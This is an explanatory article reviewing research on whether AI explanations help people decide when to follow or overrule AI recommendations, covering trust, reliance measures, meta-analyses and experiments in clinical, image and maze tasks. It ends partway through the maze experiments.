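# AI explanations in human-AI work: why they can hinder rather than help

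## What is an explanation meant to do when a person works with an AI system?

Many AI systems in hospitals, banks and public offices propose an answer or an action, called a *recommendation*, which a person then accepts or overrules. Designers often add information meant to show why the system made the recommendation, such as a ranked list of factors, a heat map over an X-ray, or a sentence or two of text. This information is called an *explanation*, and the field that builds and tests explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Engineers also use explanations to debug their models, but for the person working with the system, an explanation should help them tell which recommendations to follow and which to overrule.

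### One prescription, five explanations

A hospital pharmacist screens prescriptions before the hospital dispenses them, a task that researchers have also given to real clinicians. An AI tool recommends "confirm" or "reject" for each prescription. One is for a full dose of a cancer drug that the body clears through the kidneys. The patient is 71 and has reduced kidney function, and the tool recommends "reject". (The patient and the figures are fictional.) What the pharmacist sees next depends on the *explanation class*, the question that the explanation answers.

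| Class | Question | What the pharmacist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Why this recommendation for this prescription? | Kidney function counted heavily towards "reject", the dose somewhat less; a normal blood count pulled slightly towards "confirm" |
| Global | How does the tool judge prescriptions in general? | Across all prescriptions, dose for body size counts most, then kidney function, then the patient's other medicines |
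| Example-based | Which past cases resemble this one? | Three earlier patients with similar profiles; pharmacists rejected the prescription each time |
| Counterfactual | What would have to differ for the recommendation to change? | With the dose a quarter lower, the tool would recommend "confirm" |
| Confidence | How likely is the recommendation to be right? | 87% |

A local explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for the output, like the one about kidney function, is a *feature attribution*. For an image, software can draw these shares as a heat map over the picture, called a *saliency map*. The 87% is a *confidence score*, the system's stated probability that its recommendation is right. A bare probability may not explain anything, and lists of explanation classes differ on whether to include it. King's College London's summary of a clinical decision support experiment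 that Naiseh and colleagues published in 2023 lists the other four classes but not confidence.

The classes differ in what they let the pharmacist check. If the tool points to kidney function, she can open the laboratory report and see within seconds whether the value is as low as the tool implies. She can compare the counterfactual with the dosing rule she knows. The three earlier patients take more work to check, because she must first decide whether they resemble this one. The global explanation contains nothing about this patient. The 87% does not change the *verification cost*, the time and effort she needs to check the recommendation.

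Besides the explanation's class, the designer chooses its form and modality. *Explanation form* includes choices such as whether the same local explanation lists three factors or thirty, whether it puts the most heavily weighted first or follows the order in which pharmacists read a chart, and whether it stays fixed or expands when the pharmacist clicks. *Explanation modality* is the channel through which it reaches her, which can be text, a graph, speech or a mixture. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) also treats the communication channel as a separate component from the data, the model output and the other things that one might explain.

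In experiments, it is hard to vary one of these while holding the others fixed. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students chest X-rays under four conditions: an AI finding alone, with a text explanation, with a saliency map, or with both. The same image classifier produced the finding in all four, but the text and the map differed in content. A language component trained on radiology reports wrote the text, which could mention size and severity, while the map only marked regions of the image. A difference between the conditions could therefore come from the channel or from the content.

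### Trust and reliance

An explanation that makes the pharmacist think better of the tool won't necessarily make her accept its next recommendation. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work on AI still draws on, Lee and See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. *Reliance* is behaviour, in this case whether she follows a recommendation. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust, they write, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A pharmacist who distrusts the tool may still follow it at the end of a long shift, and one who trusts it may overrule it because she knows the patient.

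In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on the system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in what people did. A questionnaire is therefore a weak substitute for observing behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach a similar view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, based on a review of 22 studies. They argue that people can report high trust in a system that tends to agree with them, and that such reports don't show whether people follow the system only when they should.

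*Overreliance* is following an AI system's wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. The classic remedy is *trust calibration*, which means matching a person's trust to the system's reliability, both overall and case by case. Lee and See distinguish the overall match from how finely trust tracks differences in capability, which they call resolution and specificity. If a tool is right on 85% of all prescriptions, but on 95% of those for adults and far fewer of those for children, a pharmacist who trusts it equally for both may have about the right level of trust on average, but too much for children and too little for adults. A record of the tool's past accuracy could correct the average, but an explanation has to help the pharmacist judge how far to trust each recommendation, which is hard to do in a few lines of text.

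### Faithful, correct, plausible

It also matters in what sense an explanation is good. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the system computed its output, *correct* if its claims about the world are true, and *plausible* if it convinces the reader.

An explanation can easily have some of these properties without the others. For example, the tool might have learned to reject prescriptions from one particular clinic because pharmacists used to reject many of them, while the screen displays "reduced kidney function". If the patient's kidney function is reduced and any pharmacist would find the reason sensible, the explanation is correct and plausible but unfaithful. Alternatively, the tool could rely on an outdated kidney value from two years ago, which the screen presents as the patient's current one. This explanation is faithful but incorrect. It is also useful, because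 a pharmacist who compares the value with last week's result will catch the error.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations with a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its output will tend to sound right because it learned to imitate human explanations, but nothing guarantees that it reflects the computation behind the recommendation. The paper argues that this kind of explanation may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences.

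### The hope behind explanations

An explanation is meant to show a pharmacist whether the reasons for an AI's recommendation are good, so that she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Kayser and colleagues describe the goal similarly. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add that an explanation might also teach. A pharmacist who overlooked an interaction between two drugs could learn of it from the explanation, check it and change her mind.

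For this to work, the system's errors need a pattern that a person can detect. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, nobody can pick them out one by one, and the best policy is to follow the person or the system, whichever is right more often. Explanations then can't help with individual cases.

For explanations to help people judge recommendations, their quality must also track the quality of the recommendations, which is not guaranteed. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7, separately from whether the AI finding was right. They call a poor explanation of a wrong finding *revealing* and a good explanation of a right finding *convincing*. Explanations are supposed to work in these two ways, but a poor explanation of a right finding is *confusing*, and a good explanation of a wrong finding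 is *misleading*. For example, "kidney function is low" can be true of a patient for whom "reject" is the wrong recommendation because the prescriber has already lowered the dose.

The reader then has to examine the explanation critically. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who agree with a system's conclusion can scrutinize its reasoning less. If so, the pharmacist will pay less attention to the explanation when the tool has made the same mistake they have.

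Schemmer and colleagues also worry that people sometimes read an explanation as a general sign of competence, whatever it contains, and so become more likely to follow the recommendation whether it is right or wrong. Explanations can therefore both expose errors and hide them, and before running their experiment the researchers declined to predict which effect would be larger. In light of many earlier experiments, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) called appropriate reliance through explanations "elusive".

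### Measuring appropriate reliance

On one common definition, *appropriate reliance* means agreeing with the system when its recommendation is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Counting agreements can overstate reliance, because many of them would have happened without the system. If the pharmacist and the tool both choose "confirm", she may not have relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore use a *two-step workflow*, in which the person answers first, then sees the recommendation and may change the answer. They leave out the cases where the recommendation matches the first answer and compute two shares from the rest.

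- *Relative AI reliance*: among cases with a wrong first answer and a right recommendation, the share in which the person switches to the recommendation.
- *Relative self-reliance*: among cases with a right first answer and a wrong recommendation, the share in which the person stays with her own answer.

Both shares run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 take this approach. But researchers can't compute either share when a tool shows its recommendation from the start, because there is no first answer for comparison. Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave, because it is a kind of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes the person think before she can accept a recommendation.

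An invented example shows why two numbers are needed. Over some weeks, the pharmacist's first answer differs from the tool's recommendation on 30 prescriptions. The tool is right and she is wrong on 20 of them, and the reverse is true of the other 10.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, she switches | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.90 |
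| Tool wrong, she stays | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Right answers gained, minus those lost | 14 − 6 = 8 | 18 − 8 = 10 |

With the explanation, her accuracy rises, but she catches half as many of the tool's errors. She is also no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Without the explanation, she followed 70% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones; with it, she followed 90% and 80%, so the gap stayed at 10 points. Her accuracy rises because she follows the tool more often, and the tool is right in two thirds of their disagreements. If she had followed it every time, she would have gained 20 right answers and lost 10, which is the same net gain of 10 without an explanation to read.

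The same behaviour does damage when the tool is worse. If the tool were right on only 10 of the 30 and wrong on 20, the pharmacist would have a net loss of 5 right answers without the explanation and 7 with it. Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, which a hospital may not want to do. In the original example, the pharmacist makes four more good corrections with the explanation but also accepts two more of the tool's errors. If accepting one of the tool's errors does, on average, more than twice as much harm as leaving one of the pharmacist's own errors uncorrected, the explanation has made things worse.

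Real experiments show similar patterns, though the results are not always as bad. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an older type of text classifier. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that most influenced its output. With highlights, relative AI reliance, the rate of switching to right recommendations, rose from 29.59% to 38.87%, a result on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance, the rate of not switching to wrong ones, went from 71.87% to 69.45%, a change well within chance. People without highlights therefore switched to right recommendations about 30% of the time and to wrong ones about 28% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between them. With highlights, the figures were about 39% and 31%, which looks like a small gain in judgement. Average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to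 4.4 on a seven-point scale. But people with the AI's help did not do significantly better than people alone.

Examples seem to involve more of a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature attributions, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Both differences had wide intervals with one end close to zero. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is closer still to the pharmacist's case. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single fused recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in separate parts. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against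 concluding from the gain that people had learned to tell them apart.

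## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

On average, explanations add little. People usually make better decisions with an AI system's recommendation than alone, but adding an explanation has rarely made a clear further difference. Some experiments found a gain, mostly in tasks where people judge pictures. In other experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the system's errors.

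The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. That second gap was about 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. Results did not differ significantly between experiments in which the AI explained its recommendations and those in which it did not. This comparison is fairly weak evidence, because the two sets of experiments also differ in their tasks, systems and participants. The experiments run only to mid-2023, so most of them tested older classifiers rather than language models.

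Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues had asked a narrower question, using far fewer experiments, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022). People who saw AI recommendations with explanations outperformed people working alone, but did no better than people who saw only the recommendations.

### Recommendations with and without explanations

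To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers need to compare a group that sees only the AI's recommendation with a group that sees the same recommendation and an explanation. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison with 300 online workers in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and added a third group that had no AI. Half the participants read short profiles from US census data and judged whether each person had a high income. The other half judged whether criminal defendants had reoffended within two years. Everyone made 50 judgements and learned after each one whether it was correct.

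The explanation was a short rule listing the facts that had determined the system's output. For example, a rule might list a person's marital status and education if those two facts were enough to produce "high income" almost regardless of the rest of the profile. The income classifier was right about 84% of the time and the reoffending classifier about 69%.

On the income task, both groups with AI were more accurate than the group without it, but the difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed reliably. Participants followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones, so they had some sense of when the system was failing, but explanations didn't improve it. Each group had only 50 people, and the study was designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small benefit.

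Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had also used income prediction in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). In their two-step workflow, confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust case by case, but feature attributions did not, and neither made the final decisions more accurate.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose systems that were about as accurate as the participants, which leaves more room for people and systems to correct each other. Participants classified the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from the US law school admission test. The systems' recommendations improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations raised the chance that people accepted a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

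Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found a similar result among clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Recommendations from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without saliency maps and by 4.4 with them.

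The researchers also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Explanations should be most useful here, because a map that highlights the wrong part of the X-ray could reveal the bias. The biased recommendations lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without maps and by 9.1 points with them. The maps therefore recovered about 2 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2.

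### Explanations that moved people the wrong way

These tasks all ask for a choice between fixed answers, but people often use a recommendation as a starting point and adjust it. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, using data collected from 218 people in 2022. Participants read six CVs and rated each applicant's suitability for an office job from 0 to 100 while seeing an AI system's score. Three of the AI's scores matched a benchmark from graduate students of organizational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, raised or lowered the AI's score.

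The researchers designed the charts so that a careful reader could catch the errors. One chart showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against her, although the grade on her CV was above average. Yet people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw only the scores. The charts made no difference when the scores were accurate.

The researchers had predicted that explanations would make wrong scores more surprising and so help people reject them, but they found no sign of this. The finding that people stayed closer to the wrong scores comes from an exploratory analysis they ran afterwards, so it needs to be replicated.

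An experiment from 2025 also seems at first to show harm. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The workflow had two steps, and about half the participants saw a feature attribution with the system's recommendation. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the system was and how much responsibility it bore for the result.

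The researchers fitted a statistical model relating these ratings to changes of mind. Explanations made the system seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with giving up right answers for wrong recommendations. Among people with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, however, those who found the system more transparent gave up fewer right answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people catch errors but also makes them more deferential, and that the second effect is larger.

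The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than it appears in the model. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they only measured beliefs about competence and responsibility, and they did so after the task. Someone who had just changed several answers to match the system might well rate it as more competent for that reason. The direct comparison between the groups shows very little effect. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.11 with the number of right answers people gave up and at 0.04 with the number of wrong answers they corrected, and chance alone often produces correlations of that size in a sample of 200.

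Explanations can also make people agree less with a system. In *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) showed 344 people an online discussion about vaccine technology in which an AI system had flagged two of six comments as disinformation. One group saw only the flags. A second could also click to read the system's reason for each flag, and a third got a confidence score as well. Median agreement with the flags was 6 in the first group and 5 in the other two.

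It is hard to say whether this was an improvement, because Bezzaoui and colleagues measured agreement and attitudes but not accuracy. The explanations helped if the flags were wrong, but caused some underreliance if they were right. Bezzaoui and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have prompted closer scrutiny or confused people. Trust was also somewhat lower with explanations, but the published analysis is inconsistent about whether that difference is significant.

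### Where explanations helped

The clearest gains come from tasks in which people judge something by looking at it. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three experiments on mushroom hunting, run by computer scientists and psychologists in Linz, Austria. Participants used a fictitious phone app to decide whether a mushroom was edible. Every version listed the likely species with percentages, and the version with explanations added a saliency map and photographs of similar mushrooms.

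In 2023, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues published the first experiment, which they ran online with 410 people. Those who saw explanations made significantly more correct decisions, while a short lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect. The team then repeated the comparison at an arts festival, where 328 visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms, and explanations again improved decisions. A third experiment, with 501 people, tested each type of explanation separately, and the photographs of similar mushrooms helped most.

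Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that explanations improved people's judgments about photographs of food. Participants judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation did better than people without it, and those who also saw an explanation did better still. Only 19 people saw the recommendation alone, compared with 65 who also saw explanations. That would be weak evidence by itself, but the researchers repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

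Explanations have also helped experts in their own work. For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had factory workers inspect images of electronic products for defects and radiologists inspect chest X-rays for signs of disease. Some saw only an AI's recommendation, and others also saw a saliency map. The maps raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and by 4.7 among the radiologists.

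The tasks differ in what people can see for themselves and in what the explanation adds to it:

| Task | What the person has | What the explanation adds | Gain over the recommendation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income or reoffending | A few facts about a person | A rule built from the same facts | None detected |
| Fat content of a meal | A photograph | Named ingredients or similar meals | Yes |
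| Edibility of a mushroom | A photograph | Similar mushrooms and a saliency map | Yes |
| Defects in electronics | An image | A saliency map | 7.7 points |
| Disease on an X-ray | An image | A saliency map | 4.7 points |
| Cause of respiratory failure | A written case and an X-ray | A saliency map | About 1.5 points, uncertain |

Alufaisan and colleagues noticed part of this pattern in earlier work. Explanations had improved judgements about food and fake hotel reviews, but not predictions of reoffending, loan repayment, house prices or income. One possible reason was that participants in the successful experiments had only to choose between two answers. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave participants two options but still found no gain, so they suggested that explanations help only when the material is intuitive.

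That seems plausible. If a map marks a scratch on a circuit board, the inspector can look at the spot and see whether the scratch is there. But if a rule uses a defendant's age and previous convictions, the reader can confirm both facts and still not know whether this person reoffended. The usual account of the null results centers on how easily people can check an explanation.

However, having pictures does not guarantee that explanations will help. The clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment also had X-rays and saliency maps, and gained little. They had to find the cause of a patient's breathing trouble by combining the X-ray with the history and other findings, and a mark on the image is relevant to only part of that task.

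Some of the gains may have come from extra information about the task rather than a better understanding of the AI. A photograph of a similar mushroom helps someone identify a mushroom, whether or not it reveals anything about the AI. The same is true of a list of the ingredients on a plate. Neither the mushroom nor the food experiments included a group that saw this material without a recommendation, so their results can't separate the two effects.

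### Better than what?

Whether explanations improve decisions depends on the baseline. Researchers use at least three: a person deciding alone, the AI deciding alone, and a person who sees the AI's recommendation without an explanation.

Alufaisan and colleagues show how comparing people who get explained recommendations with people working alone can mislead. On the income task, the group with explained recommendations clearly did better, but the recommendation itself accounts for most or all of that improvement. Without a group that saw only the recommendation, the study would have seemed to show that explanations work.

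The AI alone is a tougher standard. Of the 200 people in this experiment who saw recommendations, only 14 were more accurate than the AI. Ten of the 14 had no explanations and four had them, though these numbers are too small to show that explanations did harm. Almost everyone would have been more accurate by following every recommendation. This weakens the claim that the person and the AI together achieved something neither could do alone, but the explanations could still be useful, since an organization may need a person to decide for reasons other than accuracy.

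The third baseline isolates the explanation's effect, but it can hide a problem with the recommendations. In the car-price experiment, after seeing the system's recommendations, the average participant corrected 0.6 of twelve answers and changed about 1.0 from right to wrong. On average, participants would have done better by keeping their first answers. Comparing the groups with and without explanations would miss this, because both saw the same poor recommendations.

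### Proxy tasks and opinions

Experiments on real decisions are expensive, so researchers often substitute a *proxy task*. In the most common one, people see an explanation and predict what the system will recommend. Good predictions show that people understand something about the system, but not that they would make better decisions with it. The task forces them to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it.

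Buçinca and colleagues tested how much this matters by running two versions of the food task. In the proxy version, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, while in the real version, 102 people judged the food themselves. Both versions used two kinds of explanation, one that showed similar meals and one that listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

People trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar meals in the proxy version, but the one that listed ingredients in the real version. They preferred the ingredient lists even though they were more accurate with similar meals when the AI was wrong.

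The proxy version didn't reveal that difference in performance either, since people predicted the AI's answers about equally well with both explanations. They did prefer the explanation that later proved better at exposing errors. A designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen well by luck, whereas asking the people doing the real task would have led to the worse choice. This is a stronger argument against using opinions to choose an explanation than against using proxy tasks.

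Even asking people to think aloud can change the result. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and most of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy version. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made participants study the explanations more closely. People may therefore pay far more attention to explanations in interviews and usability sessions, which companies often use to test a design, than they will in daily use.

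Alufaisan and colleagues also found reason to distrust what people say about how much they rely on AI. When asked how they made their decisions, 80 participants who had seen recommendations described using the data without mentioning the AI, 39 described combining the two, and only 16 said they mainly followed the AI. Yet participants' accuracy rose and fell with the accuracy of the recommendations they happened to receive.

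### Experiments that invite overreliance

Researchers also decide how often the system errs, and this can determine whether an explanation looks helpful or harmful. The car-price model was originally right 98% of the time. Matschak and colleagues altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time, to get enough errors to study. Participants therefore saw about six wrong recommendations in twelve cars, instead of about one in fifty. As with the pharmacist, an explanation that simply makes people follow the system more often does harm at the higher error rate and almost always helps at the lower one. Hunsicker and colleagues also made half of their scores wrong, all in the same direction.

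Testing people with an AI that errs often is a reasonable way to learn how they respond to errors, but it doesn't measure the average effect of explanations in practice. That effect could be better, because there are fewer errors to accept, or worse, because people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

The length of an experiment might matter as well. Participants often make 20 to 50 similar decisions in one sitting, and may start to accept whatever the system recommends because they are tired or bored. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* by having 47 participants guess people's occupations from 50 short biographies. The system was wrong on one in every five biographies. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

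Overreliance increased by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five biographies, and people spent less and less time on each decision. This fits the suspicion that long experiments make people careless, but overreliance was, if anything, higher in the short sessions. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so splitting up the experiment may have annoyed them in a different way. Zhang and colleagues also point out that people might come to trust a system as they get used to it, in which case overreliance would also grow at work.

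Fatigue from long experiments would not by itself explain why explanations so often fail to help, even if it does inflate overreliance. The groups with and without explanations usually make the same number of decisions, so fatigue should affect both. It could hide a benefit only if tired people stop reading the explanations. The benefit should then appear in the first few decisions and fade, but researchers can't see this if they report only each participant's average over all decisions.

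## Why do people skip explanations or misapply them?

To judge a recommendation by its explanation, a person has to read the explanation and draw the right conclusion from it. Experiments that compare average accuracy with and without explanations don't show which step failed. Researchers can get closer to finding out by watching people use explanations or by varying how much effort checking takes.

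### Sixteen clinicians thinking aloud

In *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust*, Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2020) gave the prescription-screening task to 4 doctors and 12 pharmacists from three UK hospitals, all of whom often used decision-support tools. Each participant worked through ten fictional scenarios on a mock-up of an AI tool, which recommended confirming or rejecting a prescription and showed an explanation. Each of the five explanation classes, including confidence, appeared once with a correct recommendation and once with an incorrect one. Participants thought aloud as they decided, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. The researchers told participants the study was about how clinicians use AI tools at work, to avoid steering them towards the explanations.

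This produced 160 encounters with an explanation. The researchers coded participants as applying the explanation in 46% of them. In most of the rest, participants skipped or misapplied it. Both problems occurred with every class, so a single badly designed screen can't account for them. Someone can ignore an explanation and still decide correctly, so the 46% doesn't measure how often decisions were correct. It may also overestimate how often people apply explanations in ordinary work, because thinking aloud seemed to make people in the food experiments study explanations more closely than they otherwise would.

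Naiseh and colleagues found five reasons people skip explanations, including a *lack of curiosity*. One participant said they had little interest in the explanation because it seemed unlikely to add anything new. Participants also showed little interest when an explanation contained many factors, and they tended to go quiet in those scenarios.

Others saw the explanation as an obstacle to finishing the task, which the researchers call *perceived goal impediment*. One participant liked the explanations but doubted they would work in practice, because doctors and pharmacists are too busy to use one to check every decision.

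A third reason was *redundant information*. One participant thought the average pharmacist didn't need to see all the factors, since some were just simple rules. Another was shown that the recommendation would change if the patient were 29, but dismissed this counterfactual explanation because everyone in the clinic already knew age mattered.

*Perceived complexity* put people off. They decided from an explanation's length whether to read it. One participant ignored a global explanation but read a counterfactual, which was shorter. Another would look only at the first three or four values in a long list, and so would miss a decisive factor in seventh place.

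The last reason was a *lack of context*. One counterfactual explanation depended on the patient being 50. The participant found this irrational because nobody can change a patient's age, and had expected something a clinician could act on, like a blood test. The explanation gave information about the tool, but the participant wanted help with the patient. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, call this a *mismatch* between the kind of information offered and the kind the reader wants. They cite a design workshop for a diagnosis tool where many doctors said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the feature attributions the designers had built in.

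### Reading the explanation and still going wrong

Participants who engaged with an explanation could go wrong in five further ways. Some *misinterpreted* it. One pharmacist saw a global explanation that gave blood tests a lot of weight, thought it meant he should screen prescriptions on blood results alone, and concluded that the tool was biased. Another participant thought a confidence score of 44% was good.

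Some *mistrusted* the explanation itself. One participant wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had ever looked at it, and another wanted to know which hospitals the data came from. These are sensible questions, although Naiseh and colleagues list this mistrust among the errors. A tool that learned from one hospital's patients may do worse at another, and the participants had no way to find out. The missing information seems more at fault here than the reader.

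In a *confirmatory search*, people read only the parts of an explanation that fit what they already think. A pharmacist who saw an example-based explanation said he would look for examples he had already come across. This is efficient, but it makes the explanation much less useful as a check, because the examples that don't fit are the ones that might change his mind. Bove and colleagues note that an explanation that contradicts an expert's knowledge can be useful because it may expose a fault in the system. It can also make experts doubt a correct recommendation.

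*Rushed understanding* only became visible in the interviews. Two participants were confident they knew how the tool worked, one of them after reading the explanations in the first two cases, but they couldn't answer follow-up questions about the details. This problem is hard for designers to notice because they would presumably have seen the same participants report in a questionnaire that the explanations were clear.

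The fifth error was *habit*. Participants gradually lost interest in the details, and one skipped an explanation because it looked similar to the previous one. This happened within only ten scenarios, although boredom with the session may have contributed. The researchers worry that a doctor who has long had good results with a tool could miss a change in its accuracy.

Sixteen people are too few to show how common each problem is among clinicians, and the study wasn't designed for that. Participants often said that in practice they would talk to a colleague or see the patient, but they could do neither in the study. Experts also make some judgements without putting them into words, so thinking aloud will miss part of what they do with an explanation. One researcher did most of the coding, and the others reviewed it. The team followed the study with co-design sessions and calls for experiments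 with more objective measures.

### When a check is worth making

Most of the reasons for skipping explanations come down to whether the benefit of reading them justifies the effort. A long explanation takes time to read, and a redundant one adds nothing. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use ideas from behavioural economics to build a general account of overreliance from this trade-off. People who receive a recommendation can do the task themselves, check the recommendation, or simply accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but lets errors through. They argue that people weigh these options, often without being aware of it, and choose the one that seems most worth the effort. On this account, overreliance is partly a choice that depends on circumstances, and an explanation reduces it only if it makes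 checking easy enough.

Suppose the pharmacist's tool errs on 20% of prescriptions, and accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as losing 10 units of time and effort. If she catches every error by comparing the explanation with the patient's record, checking saves her an average of 0.20 × 10 = 2 units per prescription. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it takes 1 unit, but not if it takes 3. If a new version of the tool errs on only 5% of prescriptions, checking saves 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, so it is no longer worthwhile even if it takes 1.

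| | Tool errs on 20% | Tool errs on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from a check | 2 | 0.5 |
| A check costs 1 | She checks | She accepts |
| A check costs 3 | She accepts | She accepts |
| Errors that pass per 100 prescriptions, if a check costs 1 | 0 | 5 |

The better tool leaves more errors in the finished work because the pharmacist catches all 20 errors in every 100 prescriptions with the old version but none of the 5 with the new one. Skipping the checks is reasonable for her, since her total burden falls from 100 units of checking effort to 50 units of harm from errors. But the errors may harm others more than they harm her. If an error does 50 units of harm to the patient and the hospital rather than 10, a check prevents an average of 2.5 units of harm even with the new tool. The hospital would then want her to keep checking, since each check takes only 1 unit of effort.

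The example also shows when an explanation matters. Suppose the pharmacist needs 3 units of effort to check a recommendation from the record alone, and an explanation cuts this to 1 by pointing her to the kidney result. With the old tool, she would now start checking. If the explanation takes 3 units to work through, it changes nothing. It also changes nothing if checking from the record alone took only 1 unit, because she was already doing it.

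Vasconcelos and colleagues think that many of the disappointing results come from two kinds of task. Some are easy enough without help, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Others are hard, but the explanation takes about as much reading as the question, as with questions from the law school admission test.

### Testing the account with mazes

To vary these costs, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 online workers in total. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. The explanation, when there was one, highlighted the AI's route. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, the highlighted line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the error.

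The first experiment had 340 participants and used easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and hard (50 by 50) mazes. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong recommendations on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route as an explanation made no clear difference on easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted. They had also expected it to help on medium mazes, but it clearly helped only on hard ones.

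This pattern fits the account, but not perfectly. The estimated reduction in overreliance was 0.16 for easy mazes, 0.92 for medium ones and 1.74 for hard ones, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no effect. The range of plausible values was −0.31 to 2.08 for medium mazes and 0.89 to 2.76 for hard ones. The range for hard mazes is entirely above zero, which is good evidence that the route helped on them. But the two ranges overlap a lot, so the evidence that it helped more on hard mazes than on medium ones is weaker.

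The second experiment changed how much effort it took to use the explanation. A new group saw the route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze. On both medium and hard mazes, they overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted line. An exploratory analysis found no difference between people with written directions and people with no explanation. The directions contained the same route as the line, so the information alone was not enough to help.

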